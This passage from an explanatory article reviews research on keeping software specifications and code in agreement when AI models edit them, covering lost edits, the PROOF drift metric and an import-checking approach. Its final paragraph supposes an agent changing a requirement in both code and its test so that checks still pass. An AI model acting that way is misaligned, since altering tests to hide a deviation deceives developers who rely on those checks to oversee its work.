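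Class splits, which are large edits, usually survived, but often with mistakes in the details. Half of the attribute renames, which are tiny edits, were lost. How noticeable an edit is may matter as much as its size. Models also leave out conditions like a limit on the number of items when they describe programs.

In one example, Dao and colleagues changed a relationship so that each "pair" could have at most one "value". GPT-5 wrote a class model that still allowed any number of values, and the schema it then wrote from that class model did too. The two outputs agreed but were both wrong, which the researchers call error masking. Less often, translating back corrected an earlier mistake.

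The benchmark involves no ordinary language or running programs, so its percentages do not carry over to specifications and code. Each test contains only one edit, whereas real changes often combine several. The tested models date from 2025, and current ones may lose fewer edits.

### Regenerating the specification to measure drift

Several groups have proposed ways to detect drift between specifications and code automatically. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF, a system in which a model writes a structured description of every function, including its inputs, its errors and the other functions it calls. Developers request changes by editing these descriptions, and the system updates the code.

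To check a specification, a model rebuilds the whole program from it without seeing the source. The score, called fidelity, is the share of the original program's passing tests that the rebuilt program also passes. After a series of changes, the system can write a fresh reference specification from the current code and compare the two:

drift = fidelity of the reference specification − fidelity of the maintained specification

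Suppose the current program passes 200 tests. A program rebuilt from the fresh reference passes 190 of them, and one rebuilt from the maintained specification passes 170. The pass rates are 95% and 85%, so the drift is 10 percentage points.

The idea is sensible, but Zhang and colleagues have not tested it. None of their experiments follows a specification through successive changes. What they measured is how well a model, Claude 5 Sonnet, could rebuild three open-source Python projects from fresh specifications:

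| Project | Lines | Tests passed at first | After two rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 9,502 | 84.9% | 100% |
| Seaborn | 29,224 | 83.5% | 100% |
| Pytest | 37,770 | 0% | 96.8% |

These are strong results for whole projects, and the three competing methods scored lower on all three projects after repair. The results also show two problems with measuring drift. Pytest's first rebuild failed every test, so a stale specification could not have scored any lower, and the measured drift would have been zero. Scoring after repair avoids this, but the system can correct the specification along with the code, and the final score then no longer applies to the text the developers maintained.

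The pass rate also depends on the model. On Seaborn, the first rebuild passed 83.5% of the tests with Claude, 72.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.7% with GPT-5.5. A team would therefore have to use the same model for both specifications, and probably repeat each rebuild to distinguish drift from chance variation. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, a single comparison on Seaborn would take about 15 million tokens, even without repairs.

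A more basic limitation is that the reference comes from the code. If the specification requires sessions to expire after 30 minutes and an agent implemented 60, the reference will contain 60. The measure then counts the original requirement as drift if a test covers it. PROOF lets a developer overwrite the old specification with the reference when the drift seems too large. This is the right fix when the specification is out of date, but if the agent made a mistake, it would delete the only record of the original requirement.

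### Refusing changes that break the agreement

Another proposal is to block changes that would make the specification and code disagree. In *The Spec Growth Engine*, Grabowski (2026) gives each part of a program its own specification, which lists what the part provides and which other parts it may use. Software compares these lists with the imports in the code. If a part imports another that its specification doesn't allow, the change cannot be merged until somebody corrects the code or the specification. This would catch new violations of import rules like those that Ghimire and Damian studied, but it would also force a team to deal with the old ones.

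The check uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time. A companion paper, *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), adds a rule that a part counts as verified only if its tests have passed since the last change. Grabowski has tried the system on small tasks but has not measured how much drift it prevents.

Imports and passing tests are also only indirect evidence of behaviour. If an agent changed the session limit from 30 to 60 minutes in both the code and its test, the imports would stay the same and the test would pass. Software that relies on these checks would accept the change even though the specification still required 30 minutes.
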